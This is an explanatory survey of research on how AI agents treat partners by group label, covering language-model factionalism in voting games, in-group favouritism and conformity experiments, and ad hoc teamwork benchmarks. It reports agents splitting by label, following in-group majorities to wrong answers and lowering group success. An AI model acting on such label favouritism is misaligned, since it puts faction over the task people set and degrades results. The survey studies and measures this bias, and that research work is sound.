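The boat-race agents learned to choose partners by colour because colour had predicted who would paddle. Language-model agents usually play together without having trained together. Developers train each model on text and many other tasks, and an experimenter then puts several models into a game described in a prompt. If an agent treats "teal" partners differently from "coral" ones, the difference must come from that earlier training and the prompt, not from self-play in the game. The experimenter can also swap the labels easily by editing a few words.

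### Minimal groups

This work is modelled on experiments on people that the psychologist Henri Tajfel published from 1970 onwards. Tajfel divided participants into two groups on a trivial basis, such as a preference for one painter over another. Each participant then shared out rewards between other people, knowing little more than each recipient's group. Participants tended to favour their own group, even though, as *Truth or Tribe* (2026) points out, membership had no material consequences. Some accepted a smaller gain for their own group to keep it further ahead of the other.

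Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave a similar task to 64 language-model agents in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*. Each agent chose one of 13 ways to divide points between two recipients, where more for one always meant less for the other. When the recipients came from different groups, agents tended to favour their own. This bias disappeared when the prompt described the other group as human, although the boundary between the groups was as clear as before. The effect of a group label therefore depends on how the prompt describes the other group.

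### Elections, exclusions and exam questions

In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice and colleagues studied whole groups of agents making a joint decision. They built groups of 9, 12 and 25 agents from three, four and five families of open-weight models, which anyone can download. The families were Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM. In each round, every agent votes and sends its vote with a short message to two others of its choice. It receives only the messages addressed to it. The groups worked on three tasks:

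- **Leader election:** The group succeeds if one agent gets at least 75% of the votes within 20 rounds.
- **Exclusion:** Agents vote to remove one another, and each removal takes about two thirds of the votes. The group succeeds if it shrinks to the size of its smallest family within 20 rounds, or 30 rounds for groups of 25.
- **GPQA-Diamond:** The group elects a representative, whose answer to a difficult multiple-choice science question becomes the group's answer.

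No agent earns anything for itself or its family. The researchers hid the family names, showed the true ones, or shuffled them so that every agent had a false one. They also replaced the names with colours, which either matched the families or were shuffled. Some groups had equal numbers from each family (such as 3/3/3 in a group of nine) and others had unequal numbers (such as 4/3/2). The researchers ran each configuration of the two games 50 times, and each configuration of the third task once for each of its 198 questions.

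### Agreement graphs

Del Giudice and colleagues checked whether a group had split by drawing a graph with an arrow from each agent to every agent it had written to. Each arrow's weight is the share of messages after which the recipient's next vote matched the sender's. If agent 1 writes to agent 2 in four rounds and agent 2's next vote matches agent 1's three times, the weight is 3/4.

The researchers compared this graph with the labels in two ways. First, they divided the average weight between agents with the same label by the average weight between agents with different labels. This ratio was about 2.5 in elections with nine agents, equal families and true names. Second, they used a standard algorithm, which wasn't given the labels, to cluster agents that often voted alike after contact. They measured how well the clusters matched the labels using adjusted mutual information, which is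 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a match no better than chance. They counted a configuration as split only if both measures passed their statistical tests.

Both measures depend on how often agents messaged each other as well as how often they agreed. Pairs that never exchanged a message count as zero in the ratio, and the clustering uses the total number of matching votes. A group whose members wrote mainly to others with their own label would therefore appear split even if every sender's messages were equally persuasive. A matching vote also doesn't prove persuasion, since the recipient may have intended to vote that way anyway.

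### Groups that followed false names

In the two games, the agents split along the visible labels in all 24 configurations with true or shuffled family names. They did not split along family lines in any of the 12 configurations with hidden names. The table gives the cluster scores for groups of nine.

| Labels shown | Clusters compared with | Election, 3/3/3 | Election, 4/3/2 | Exclusion, 3/3/3 | Exclusion, 4/3/2 |
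|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | True families | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| True names | True families | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Shuffled names | Visible names | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Shuffled names | True families | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Shuffled colours | Visible colours | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Shuffled colours | True families | −0.03 | 0.01 | −0.05 | −0.12 |

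Shuffling the labels separates the effect of a label from the effect of the model behind it. After the shuffle, the clusters followed the labels. Colour labels had the same effect, so the reputations of companies and their models can't fully explain the clustering. The groups answering science questions also split by name when names were visible, with scores of 0.17 to 0.40, compared with at most 0.05 when names were hidden.

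Most agents could not have noticed that their label was false. When the researchers asked unlabeled models which family they belonged to, only 35% of answers were correct. Models given a false label repeated it in 78% of answers and named their true family in 11%.

Models predicted text from their own family slightly better than text from other families. This difference depended on the true families, regardless of which labels the agents saw, so it can't explain why the clusters followed the labels. The splits also appeared in groups without Gemma and in groups where all the models used the same sampling settings.

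### Why true families reappeared in the 4/3/2 groups

With shuffled names, the clusters also matched the true families significantly in two configurations, both with nine agents divided 4/3/2. The method of shuffling explains this match, which could otherwise suggest that agents recognised others from their own family.

The researchers gave every agent a false label but kept the number of each label the same. In a group of four Qwen, three Gemma and two Nemotron agents, the four "Qwen" labels must then go to four of the five non-Qwen agents. If the fifth is a Gemma, both Nemotron agents are called "Qwen", and if it is a Nemotron, all three Gemma agents are. Either way, every agent in one true family has the same visible label, so clusters that follow the labels will also partly match the families.

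The researchers shuffled the colours differently, so that every family was spread over at least two colours and every colour included at least two families. The match with true families then disappeared, as the last row of the table shows. If agents had recognised related models by their writing, they should still have clustered with them.

### What the labels cost

On average over the two games, showing true family names increased the number of rounds by 30% and the number of tokens (the pieces of text that a model generates) by 55%, and reduced the success rate from 96% to 81%. The averages for rounds and success leave out Exclusion with 25 agents, which was nearly impossible. Groups in that setting succeeded in 8 of 100 runs without names and in none with names.

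| Task | Agents | Success, no names | Success, shuffled names | Success, true names | Rounds, no names | Rounds, true names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election | 9 | 100% | 97% | 96% | 6.9 | 9.8 |
| Election | 12 | 99% | 96% | 86% | 7.2 | 10.5 |
| Election | 25 | 99% | 85% | 84% | 7.9 | 10.9 |
| Exclusion | 9 | 100% | 95% | 89% | 12.0 | 13.9 |
| Exclusion | 12 | 83% | 58% | 50% | 17.3 | 18.8 |
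| GPQA-Diamond | 9 | 82% | 72% | 75% | 8.4 | 11.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 12 | 72% | 62% | 64% | 12.6 | 14.5 |

False names were also harmful, so the harm does not depend on agents knowing who their partners really are. The estimates of harm cover only family names, and colours might be more or less harmful. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding the names from the agents while keeping them available to the software that assigns work.

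### Favouritism or a way to organise votes

Del Giudice and colleagues call these splits factionalism and relate them to Tajfel's findings. But agents could split by label without preferring their own kind. Nine agents looking for a leader face a problem like the lever game, because no candidate stands out and each agent can write to only two others per round. Saying "Let's all back the Gemma candidate" narrows the choice. On this reading, the label is a focal point, like a landmark where two separated friends might meet.

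Slow elections are consistent with both explanations. A useful focal point should speed up a decision, but three labels provide three rival focal points. In a 3/3/3 group, each family can quickly unite behind its own candidate and then get stuck, because a leader needs seven votes.

Groups of unequal size provide a better test. If the agents were only coordinating, they could all support a candidate from the largest family, which would make labels less harmful in a 4/3/2 group than in a 3/3/3 group. Del Giudice and colleagues found no significant difference in harm between equal and unequal groups. The agents evidently didn't use this rule well, although they may still have been using labels to coordinate, but badly.

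The agents' own words are mixed evidence of favouritism. In the first round of one game of Exclusion, an agent labelled Nemotron reasoned that it did not know the others' strategies and could try to coordinate with other Nemotron agents. This is an attempt to organise votes. In an election, an agent labelled GPT wrote that supporting a Qwen candidate "weakens our collective influence", which sounds like favouritism, but an agent labelled Gemma campaigned for a GPT candidate. Another agent, answering a science question, voted for a fellow Qwen agent "since Qwen models are usually reliable". That is closer to statistical discrimination, because the agent treated the label as evidence of ability.

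Some features of the games may also have encouraged agents to think in groups. In the election prompt, the leader is the group's only direct channel to humans and will pass on their orders, which gives agents a reason to care who wins. In Exclusion with equal families, the target size equals the size of one family, so keeping one family and removing the rest is an obvious plan. This may be why the splits were stronger in Exclusion. A group that had to agree on a city instead of an agent could still use labels to organise its votes, but no candidate would belong to any agent's family.

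### Labels with no votes to coordinate

In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested the opposite case, in which labels can affect a decision but there is nothing to coordinate. They showed a model seven peers giving the same wrong answer to a question, then had it answer. They measured how often the model abandoned its own answer for the peers' answer, across 12 open-weight models and nine sets of questions.

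Without labels, the models adopted the wrong answer in 13.3% of trials. When the prompt assigned the model to Group Blue, the rate was 16.4% with Blue peers and 4.2% with Green peers. Swapping the colours reproduced these results to within 1%, so the models responded to whether their peers' label matched their own, not to the colour itself. A human majority did not produce the same distrust, which resembles the result of Wang and colleagues.

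Models followed a wrong majority from their own group more often when one member of the other group gave the right answer. The rate rose from 16.7% to 21.4% of trials, averaged over colours, model families and the division between AI and humans.

These results show that labels can influence language models even when the labels can't help organise votes. But the influence shrank when the models reasoned step by step before answering. With this reasoning, they adopted the wrong answer in 6.7% of trials without labels, 8.0% with Blue peers and 4.8% with Green peers. The agents in the election also reasoned before voting, so a mere preference for their own label probably doesn't explain such strong splits. The comparison is loose, because the models and tasks were different and trusting a peer's answer differs from doing that peer a favour.

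### Favours that cost something

Tajfel's participants and the agents of Wang and colleagues divided rewards between others, so they gave up nothing by favouring their own group. Chen compared two versions of a task in which an agent divides ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other group. In the first version, the agent can't keep any points, as in the earlier studies. In the second it can, so favouring its group means giving up points it could have kept. Favouritism is the points given to the agent's own group minus those given to the other.

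Chen separated the effects of group labels and history on favouritism. The label effect is the increase from showing the labels to an agent without history. The history effect is the further increase when the agent also has a record of ten earlier rounds.

| Model | Label effect, costless | Label effect, costly | History effect, costless | History effect, costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
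| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 7.75 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 1.91 | 4.45 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

Among the 12 OpenAI models with a clear label effect in the costless task, the median effect fell from about 6 points to about 2 when favours became costly. Small changes in wording also affected the results. GPT-4.1 mini gave one side everything in more than half of its splits, but in only a quarter when the reminder that the agent receives nothing either way was removed. The history effect is small in the costless task partly because agents already give most of the points to their own group based on the label alone, which leaves little room for an increase.

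Part of the change in favouritism comes from agents giving away more points. An agent that gives away ten points and sends 70% of them to its own group has a favouritism of 4. If it keeps five of the ten and divides the rest in the same proportion, its favouritism falls to 2, although its preference between the groups is the same. Agents kept 3.4 to 8.7 points without a history, but fewer than 3 with a history on nearly all the models, which enlarges the history effect.

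Voting in the leader election resembles the task that requires no sacrifice, because an agent gives up nothing of its own by voting for a candidate with its own label. The whole group may fail as a result, but all the agents share that loss.

### Copying the group and judging individuals

Chen then replaced the real histories with scripted ones. When each group had favoured itself in the script, GPT-5.6 Terra favoured its own group by 9.0 points. When everyone had divided points equally, it favoured its own group by only 0.2. When its own group had favoured the other side, it favoured the other side by 9.0. All 15 OpenAI models reversed in this last case, though GPT-4.1 nano did so only slightly. A fixed preference for one's own group would not reverse, so these agents were mostly copying what they had seen their group do.

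GPT-6 Astra's results show how misleading a game without such a script can be. It divided points equally in 590 of 592 decisions when the groups formed their own history, but favoured its own group by 5.6 points after the script in which groups favoured themselves. Its equal divisions in the live games had kept the history fair. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards the other group (−3.2) much more readily than favouritism towards its own (0.8).

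Copying could help explain how elections split. If a few agents start by backing others with their label, the rest may assume this is the custom and follow it. A small preference would then grow much as it does between the corridor robots, but within one conversation and without further training. Del Giudice and colleagues calculate their scores over whole runs, so the scores can't show whether the splits grew this way.

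With the stronger models, an individual's record can override group membership, as it did in Chen's test with the stingy group member and the generous outsider. In another script, one member of the agent's group was caught cheating. With 14 of 15 models, that member's points fell to about zero, while favouritism towards uninvolved members changed by less than a point.

Labels matter more when there is no individual record. After ten rounds, GPT-4.1 mini favoured strangers with its own group's label by about 3.5 points more than it did without a history. These findings are less secure for small and mid-sized models. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose removed GPT-4.1 mini's history effect, and Chen makes the strong claim about history only for the nine models where the effect held under every wording.

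### Separating a message from its sender

A label on a message can change how an agent responds to it, but this effect is hard to isolate because different senders usually write different messages. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) separated the effects of label and text by replaying decisions with the text or its apparent source changed. In their experiments, two copies of a small language model repeatedly chose between actions A and B. Without messages, agents changed their action between rounds 63.8% of the time. When they exchanged one-sentence messages before each choice, this fell to 18.9%.

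For the replays, the researchers kept the record of earlier rounds fixed, changed only the latest message, and read off the probability p that the model would choose A in each round. If p is 0.9 in one round and 0.8 in the next, independent choices in the two rounds differ with probability 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, which is the expected switching rate. The table shows how many percentage points lower this rate was with each version of the message than with the message deleted.

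| Text | Presented as | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's message | Partner's | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Partner's message | Agent's own | 4.4 | 1.3 | −0.5 | −2.1 |
| Agent's own message | Partner's | 13.1 | 5.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Agent's own message | Agent's own | 4.7 | 1.6 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Irrelevant facts | Partner's | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |
| Irrelevant facts | Unrelated text | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |

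For Qwen, the partner's message steadied the agent's choices by 12.9 points when the prompt attributed it to the partner, but by only 4.4 points when the prompt attributed the same words to the agent itself. Attribution alone accounts for this 8.5-point difference. Replacing the message with irrelevant facts, such as the colour of the sky, while still attributing them to the partner changed the result by 21 points because of the change in content.

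The effect of attribution depends on the content of the message. Naming the partner as the source made a relevant message more steadying for Qwen but made irrelevant facts unsettling. The table would be misleading if it included only one kind of text, just as a marker effect measured only among cooperators can be wrong for defectors.

The effect of a message also depended on what the partner had just done. After the partner chose A, Gemma's expected switching was 11.9 points higher with a selfish message than with a message about mutual benefit. After the partner chose B, it was 24.3 points lower with the selfish message.

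Replays measure only the immediate effect of the latest message. In full games, messages reduced Granite's switching by 73.5 points, but its replays show almost no effect of the partner's latest message. Most of the reduction must have come from something else, such as the history that earlier messages helped create.

The same method could test the labels in the leader election. A tester would keep the conversation and a message such as "vote for agent 2" fixed, change the sender's label from GPT to Qwen, and compare the probability of a vote for agent 2 under each label. Del Giudice and colleagues came close to this by measuring the probability each model assigned to its peers' votes. On average, models assigned a higher probability to votes by peers with their own visible label. But they took the conversations for each labelling condition from separate runs, so the conversations changed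 along with the labels.

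## Tests with unfamiliar partners

Replaying a conversation under a different sender's name shows whether an agent responds to the name, but not how well it would work with a new partner. Researchers test that by pairing trained agents with partners they have never encountered. The scores depend heavily on which partners the researchers choose, and a high score can have more than one explanation.

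### Ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination

*Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) defined the challenge of ad hoc teamwork as building an agent that can collaborate efficiently and robustly with previously unknown teammates on tasks to which all of them can contribute. One of its examples is a pick-up game of soccer, in which a good player soon notices whether the others are stronger or weaker, and goes in goal if nobody else has. The designer controls only the one agent. Its teammates may be old programs that nobody can alter, and they need not know that they belong to a team.

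Stone and colleagues also proposed a procedure for comparing two agents:

1. Collect a pool of competent teammates. A teammate is competent if it belongs to at least one team from the pool that reaches a minimum average score on every task.
2. Draw a task at random, and a team from the pool that reaches the minimum on it.
3. Remove a random member of the team. Let each of the two agents fill the vacancy in turn, and record the team's score.
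4. Repeat many times. The agent with the higher total is the better ad hoc teammate for that pool and those tasks.

The agents may know what the pool contains, but not which members they have joined.

Zero-shot coordination assumes more about the partner than ad hoc teamwork does, because it assumes that the partner's designers also built it for first meetings. Hu and colleagues add that ad hoc teamwork usually involves learning about the partner during play, while a zero-shot agent has a fixed policy and no time to update it. This second difference is less clear, because a fixed policy with memory can still respond to what the partner does, for example by repeating a lever after a match.

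The two problems can have opposite answers. In the lever game with nine 1-point levers and one 0.9-point lever, self-play partners never pull the 0.9 lever. As Treutlein and colleagues point out, an ad hoc agent trained to work with them would choose at random among the other nine, earning 1/9 of a point on average. Partners designed to coordinate with strangers all pull the 0.9 lever, so the best reply is to pull it too and earn 0.9. Each strategy earns nothing with the other kind of partner.

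In a mixed pool, the better choice depends on the proportions. If a share p of the partners are zero-shot agents, the 0.9 lever earns 0.9p and any other lever earns (1 − p)/9. The 0.9 lever is better once p exceeds about 11%. Two researchers who tested the same pair of agents on different pools could therefore reach opposite rankings, each correct for its own pool.

### Choosing partners and scoring the results

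A test requires partners that the agent did not train with, and these partners should call for different replies. Two partners may move quite differently and still have the same best reply, so *CooT* (2025) uses a procedure that compares the best replies to candidate partners instead of the partners themselves. It describes each best reply by a vector of behavioural features, calculates how similar the vectors are, and takes the determinant of the similarity matrix. For two vectors of length 1 with similarity c, the determinant is 1 − c², which is 0 if the best replies are the same and 1 if they have nothing in common. The procedure draws several sets of partners, keeps the one with the largest determinant, and adds earlier versions of the chosen partners to cover lower levels of skill.

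*JaxAHT* (2026) provides partners trained by reinforcement learning, partners that follow hand-written rules and partners derived from records of human play. In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) make the test harder by training agents on data from games with learned partners, then pairing them with partners that follow hand-written rules. Because the agents' two positions may differ, *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) tests each pair in both arrangements.

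Average scores can mislead because some partners allow much higher scores than others. Suppose the best possible score is 20 with a weak partner and 200 with a strong one. Agent X scores 20 and 160, and agent Y scores 2 and 190. Y has the higher average, 96 against 90, although it almost completely fails with the weak partner. *ZSC-Eval* (2023) recommends comparing each score with that of an approximate best reply to the same partner. *ConventionPlay* does this with a ratio:

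η(π, partner) = J(π, partner) / J\*(partner),

where J\* is the highest return that any policy could achieve with that partner. X averages 0.9 on this measure and Y about 0.53. Researchers usually have to estimate J\* by training an agent for each partner, and if that training falls short, the ratio will be too high.

Some partners can follow several conventions. For these partners, *ConventionPlay* sets J\* to the best score available with any convention the partner knows. To reach J\*, an agent may have to try a convention and see whether the partner follows, instead of settling for the first one that works.

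### Symmetry-breaking augmentation

Partners are expensive to train, and a small set may cover few of the possible conventions. Hammond, Craggs and colleagues (2024), in *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, get more variety from the partners they already have. In each training episode they pick a partner π_j from the training set and a symmetry φ of the task, and train the agent π_A to maximise

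average of J(φ(π_A), π_j) over all partners j and all φ in Φ.

Relabelling the agent's side has the same effect as relabelling its partners the opposite way. So even if an agent's training partners all keep right, relabelling also exposes it to their mirror images, who keep left.

Other-play uses the same relabelling to discourage codes that depend on labels. Both players are still learning, so they abandon such a code when it stops earning reward. In symmetry-breaking augmentation, the partner is frozen and keeps its code, so the agent gains by working out which version of the code it faces.

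A version of the two-round game with ten equal levers and no penalty for a mismatch shows the effect of augmentation. Agents trained with five partners, each of which always pulled a different lever, and were then tested with partners for all ten levers. Without augmentation, an agent scored 1.2 points in training: 0.2 for guessing among five levers and 1 for following the partner in the second round. It scored only 0.6 with the test partners because it failed to follow those that pulled the other five levers. With augmentation, it scored 1.1 in both settings, which is the highest expected score when the first round is a guess among ten levers.

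Hammond and colleagues used some existing self-play Hanabi agents as training partners and the rest as test partners, and they varied the number used for training. The agents came from two populations, one trained with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD) and the other with independent Q-learning (IQL), a simpler method.

| Training partners | SAD, without | SAD, with augmentation | IQL, without | IQL, with augmentation |
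|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.15 | 9.12 | 11.52 | 11.84 |
| 6 | 13.09 | 15.40 | 15.04 | 16.08 |
| All but 2 | 14.69 | 16.34 | 15.34 | 15.95 |

Augmentation made no significant difference with a population of other-play agents, which had few colour-based codes to relabel. The scores were 19.27 without it and 19.39 with it. For agents trained with SAD partners, augmentation raised the score with other-play partners they had never met from 15.69 to 17.72.

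The Hanabi agents may not have learned to recognise codes as the lever agents did. Those trained with self-play partners gave noticeably fewer colour hints after augmentation, evidently because a colour hint might trigger an unexpected reaction. Avoiding risky signals works well with partners that have private codes, but it deprives other partners of useful information. Agents trained with SAD partners and augmentation did significantly worse with off-belief-learning agents, which know the colour of about 65% of the cards they play and so depend on colour hints.

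### Blocked states and changing kitchens

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, create variety without a list of symmetries. Their method, State-Blocked Coordination, trains two policies side by side. The first learns to do the task while avoiding certain situations, such as a particular square of a kitchen. It loses reward for coming close to them:

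penalised reward = R − α Σ 1/(distance to blocked state + ε).

Here α sets the size of the penalty, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Changing the blocked states forces the first policy to find different routes. The researchers test the second policy, which trains half the time with copies of itself and half with the first policy. It receives the ordinary reward and no information about what is blocked. As training continues, the method blocks essential places such as the plate dispenser less often, because the second policy learns little from a partner that can't pick up a plate.

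The researchers tested the method in a task where four agents start in the middle of a grid and must spread out to four goals, which they can divide up in 24 ways. They also used the original Overcooked, in which both cooks can see the whole kitchen. The table compares the method with ordinary self-play and with fictitious co-play, which trains an agent with self-play partners saved at several stages of their training. Each cell gives the self-play score, then the cross-play score.

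| Task | Ordinary self-play | Fictitious co-play | State-Blocked Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four goals | 990 / 77 | 987 / 236 | 982 / 957 |
| Counter Circuit | 158 / 32 | 103 / 107 | 246 / 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 / 41 | 159 / 166 | 333 / 316 |
| Cramped Room | 253 / 187 | 224 / 227 | 257 / 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 / 10 | 128 / 140 | 193 / 160 |

Both kinds of training partner were necessary. In Counter Circuit, the cross-play score fell from 168 to 38 without the blocked partners and to 69 without the copies. The method also did best with partners that other methods had trained. However, Kang and colleagues tuned its settings separately for each environment, which may have given it an advantage.

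Forty people then played one-minute games of Overcooked without knowing which method had produced their partner. The order of the methods was balanced. State-Blocked Coordination had the highest scores in all five kitchens and the fewest collisions per delivery, and people rated it highest for smooth collaboration.

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, vary the task instead of the partner. Their agents train only in self-play, but in kitchens drawn from about 10¹⁷ possible layouts. A rule like "go to the third square from the left" is useless across so many layouts, so agents have to learn habits that work in any kitchen, such as keeping out of each other's way.

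Jha and colleagues tested their cross-environment agents with 80 people in one of two kitchens that the agents had not seen in training. The agents outscored fictitious co-play but not E3T, which adds random actions to the partner's behaviour in training and teaches the agent to predict its partner's actions. E3T had trained in the kitchen used for the test. People nevertheless rated the cross-environment agents as more adaptable, more consistent and less frustrating, and bumped into them less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that an agent which adapts to a person also adapts to that person's poor strategy, and so scores fewer points. If so, the score alone understates the agent's ability to adapt to unfamiliar partners, which the test is meant to measure.

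### Human-like partners in Hanabi

Tests with people are slow and hard to repeat, so the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) uses four programs that play Hanabi like people, two for two-player games and two for three-player games. These human proxies were first trained to imitate players in 147,621 online games, then improved by reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from the imitation. After imitation alone, the three-player versions scored zero in about 71% of games among themselves, compared with 0.27% after reinforcement learning.

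Entrants receive only 3,079 of the human games. The proxies stay on the organisers' server, and each entrant registers in advance and gets a single run of 1,000 games, which makes it hard to tune an agent to these partners. The table gives the first results. A team that loses all its lives scores 0.

| Method | Two players, mean | Two players, median | Three players, mean | Three players, median |
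|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | 21.04 | 22 | – | – |
| Best reply to an imitation of the 3,079 games | 19.41 | 20 | 11.89 | 12 |
| Fictitious co-play | 14.01 | 16 | 11.55 | 6 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 19 | 12.87 | 18 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 | 14 | 6.34 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | 9.91 | 0 | 14.62 | 18 |
| Human proxies | 22.76 | 23 | 20.86 | 21 |

Off-belief learning used no human games and still reached about 92% of the proxies' own score. Other-play's median is well above its mean because its games tended to go either well or very badly. This result is not comparable with other-play's earlier score with board game club members, because they kept their points in games that went very badly. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, played only 100 games and is far behind current models.

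The proxies chose the same move as a human player 63% of the time in two-player games and about 44% in three-player games. They also gave hints about as often as people did. Dizdarević and colleagues had not yet tested them in games with people. The original players all used the conventions of one online community, so a high score shows compatibility with that community more than with people in general.

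Results also depend on which people take part. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) reports that two AI agents outscored human experts when everyone played with strangers. But the experts, each with more than 500 hours of play, seemed to do better than the agents when their partner was another expert, although there were few such games.

### What a high score leaves open

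An agent can score well with unfamiliar partners without responding to what they do. It may rely on markers that still predict their behaviour, or it may act the same way with everyone. Jha and colleagues warn that all the agents trained by one method might happen to circle a kitchen clockwise, and so score well together without being able to adapt.

One way to check whether an agent responds to its partners is to work out the best score it could get without observing them. If 90% of unfamiliar partners in a corridor keep right, a robot that always keeps right scores 0.9 with its camera off. If half of them keep left, the same robot scores 0.5. A score of 0.9 with this second group therefore shows that the robot responds to something about its partners, though it may be responding only to their paint.

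Researchers can also check whether an agent's scores improve as it plays more episodes with the same partner. Jing and colleagues tested agents designed to learn from their record of earlier episodes without further training. The agents' scores stayed flat over many episodes and were often below those of simple random baselines. Flat scores are harder to interpret when they start high, because the agent may have identified its partner at once or never needed to.

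Hiding markers of a player's identity rules them out as an explanation for the results, but it doesn't measure how much an agent relies on them. In the 2022 Hanabi experiment, all players had random usernames. The AI agents also paused before moving, for longer when the choice was less clear, because their speed could have revealed that they were AIs. This made the comparison of the agents' play fair, but it can't show how either side would have behaved if it had known who the other was.

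### A crossed test with a change midway

A more informative test would remove the link between partners' markers and their behaviour, then change that behaviour while the agent is playing. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, 90% of red partners and 10% of blue partners in training were cooperators. Cooperators help in 80% of rounds and defectors in 20%. The test adds green partners, a colour the agent has never seen, and makes half the partners of each colour cooperators and half defectors. Helping a defector must lower the agent's reward, as paddling with a flailing partner does in the boat race. Otherwise the agent could do equally well by always helping.

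Each episode lasts 30 rounds. In half of the episodes, the partner switches from one behaviour to the other after round 10 but keeps its colour. In the rest it carries on as before, so that the tester can tell a response to the switch from ordinary drift. Different kinds of agent would then produce different results:

| What the agent relies on | Round 1 | Round 10 | After the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
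| Colour | Favours red over blue | Still favours red | No change |
| First impressions | No preference | Favours cooperators | Keeps its earlier opinion |
| Recent behaviour | No preference | Favours cooperators | Follows the new behaviour |
| Nothing about the partner | No preference | No preference | No change |

An agent can also use both colour and behaviour, for instance by relying on a partner's colour at first and then learning from how it behaves. Tests with green partners show how the agent treats a partner whose colour it has not encountered before. Several new colours would be better than one, since an agent might react unusually to a particular colour.

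The tester can measure how quickly the agent adapts by counting the rounds until its cooperation rate has moved halfway to its new level. The new level is the rate at which the agent cooperates with partners that behaved in the new way from the start. If the agent never gets halfway in some episodes, the tester should report this separately and not leave those episodes out of the average.

The result can be judged against an agent that assumes partners never change. As before, each help multiplies the odds that the partner is a cooperator by four, and each refusal divides them by four. Ten rounds with a cooperator bring about eight helps and two refusals, which multiply the odds by 4⁶, or 4,096. After the switch, refusals outnumber helps by 0.6 per round on average, so the agent would need about ten rounds to return to even odds with a green partner, if it began with no opinion. It would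 need almost 13 rounds with a red partner, whose odds began at 9 to 1, and between seven and eight with a blue one.

An agent that expects a 5% chance of a switch in every round would react much faster. After two refusals in a row, it would rate the partner as more likely than not to be a defector, whatever the partner's colour. A slow response may therefore mean only that the agent has never had a partner that changed. The difference in response speed between red and green partners is better evidence that the agent relies on colour, and a gap much larger than three rounds would be hard to justify from its experience.

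### Which published tests include these parts

The 2021 boat race comes closest to the crossed part of this design because it includes a test on uncorrelated colours, but the agents already knew both colours and the bots never changed strategy. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* also includes uncooperative partners. It runs 100 episodes each with a cooperator, a defector and a mixed bot in a mining game from the Melting Pot collection, but it doesn't vary a marker separately.

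Most tests of ad hoc teamwork exclude uncooperative partners by definition. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) lists collaborative teammates as one of the field's key assumptions. This assumption holds in the Hanabi and Overcooked tests, where partners may be clumsy or use a strange convention but are all trying to score.

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tests a language model on each task alone, in a team where nothing goes wrong, and in a team with a problem, such as a teammate who pushes it to cheat. Only tasks that the model can solve alone count towards its score, so a failure in the team is unlikely to come from a lack of skill. Swapping the teammates' names between the two team conditions would also test whether the model's behaviour depends on those names.

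Researchers have studied midway changes in a partner the least. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022) lists adapting to changes as one of the four main things an ad hoc agent must do, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Interaction* (2022) notes that the field does not usually address teammates who learn or change over time. Jing and colleagues keep each partner's policy fixed so that the agent has only one thing to work out. The adaptive partners in *ConventionPlay* and the human proxies in Hanabi react to the agent, but because the agent itself prompts these reactions, they can't show how quickly it would notice a partner that changed independently.
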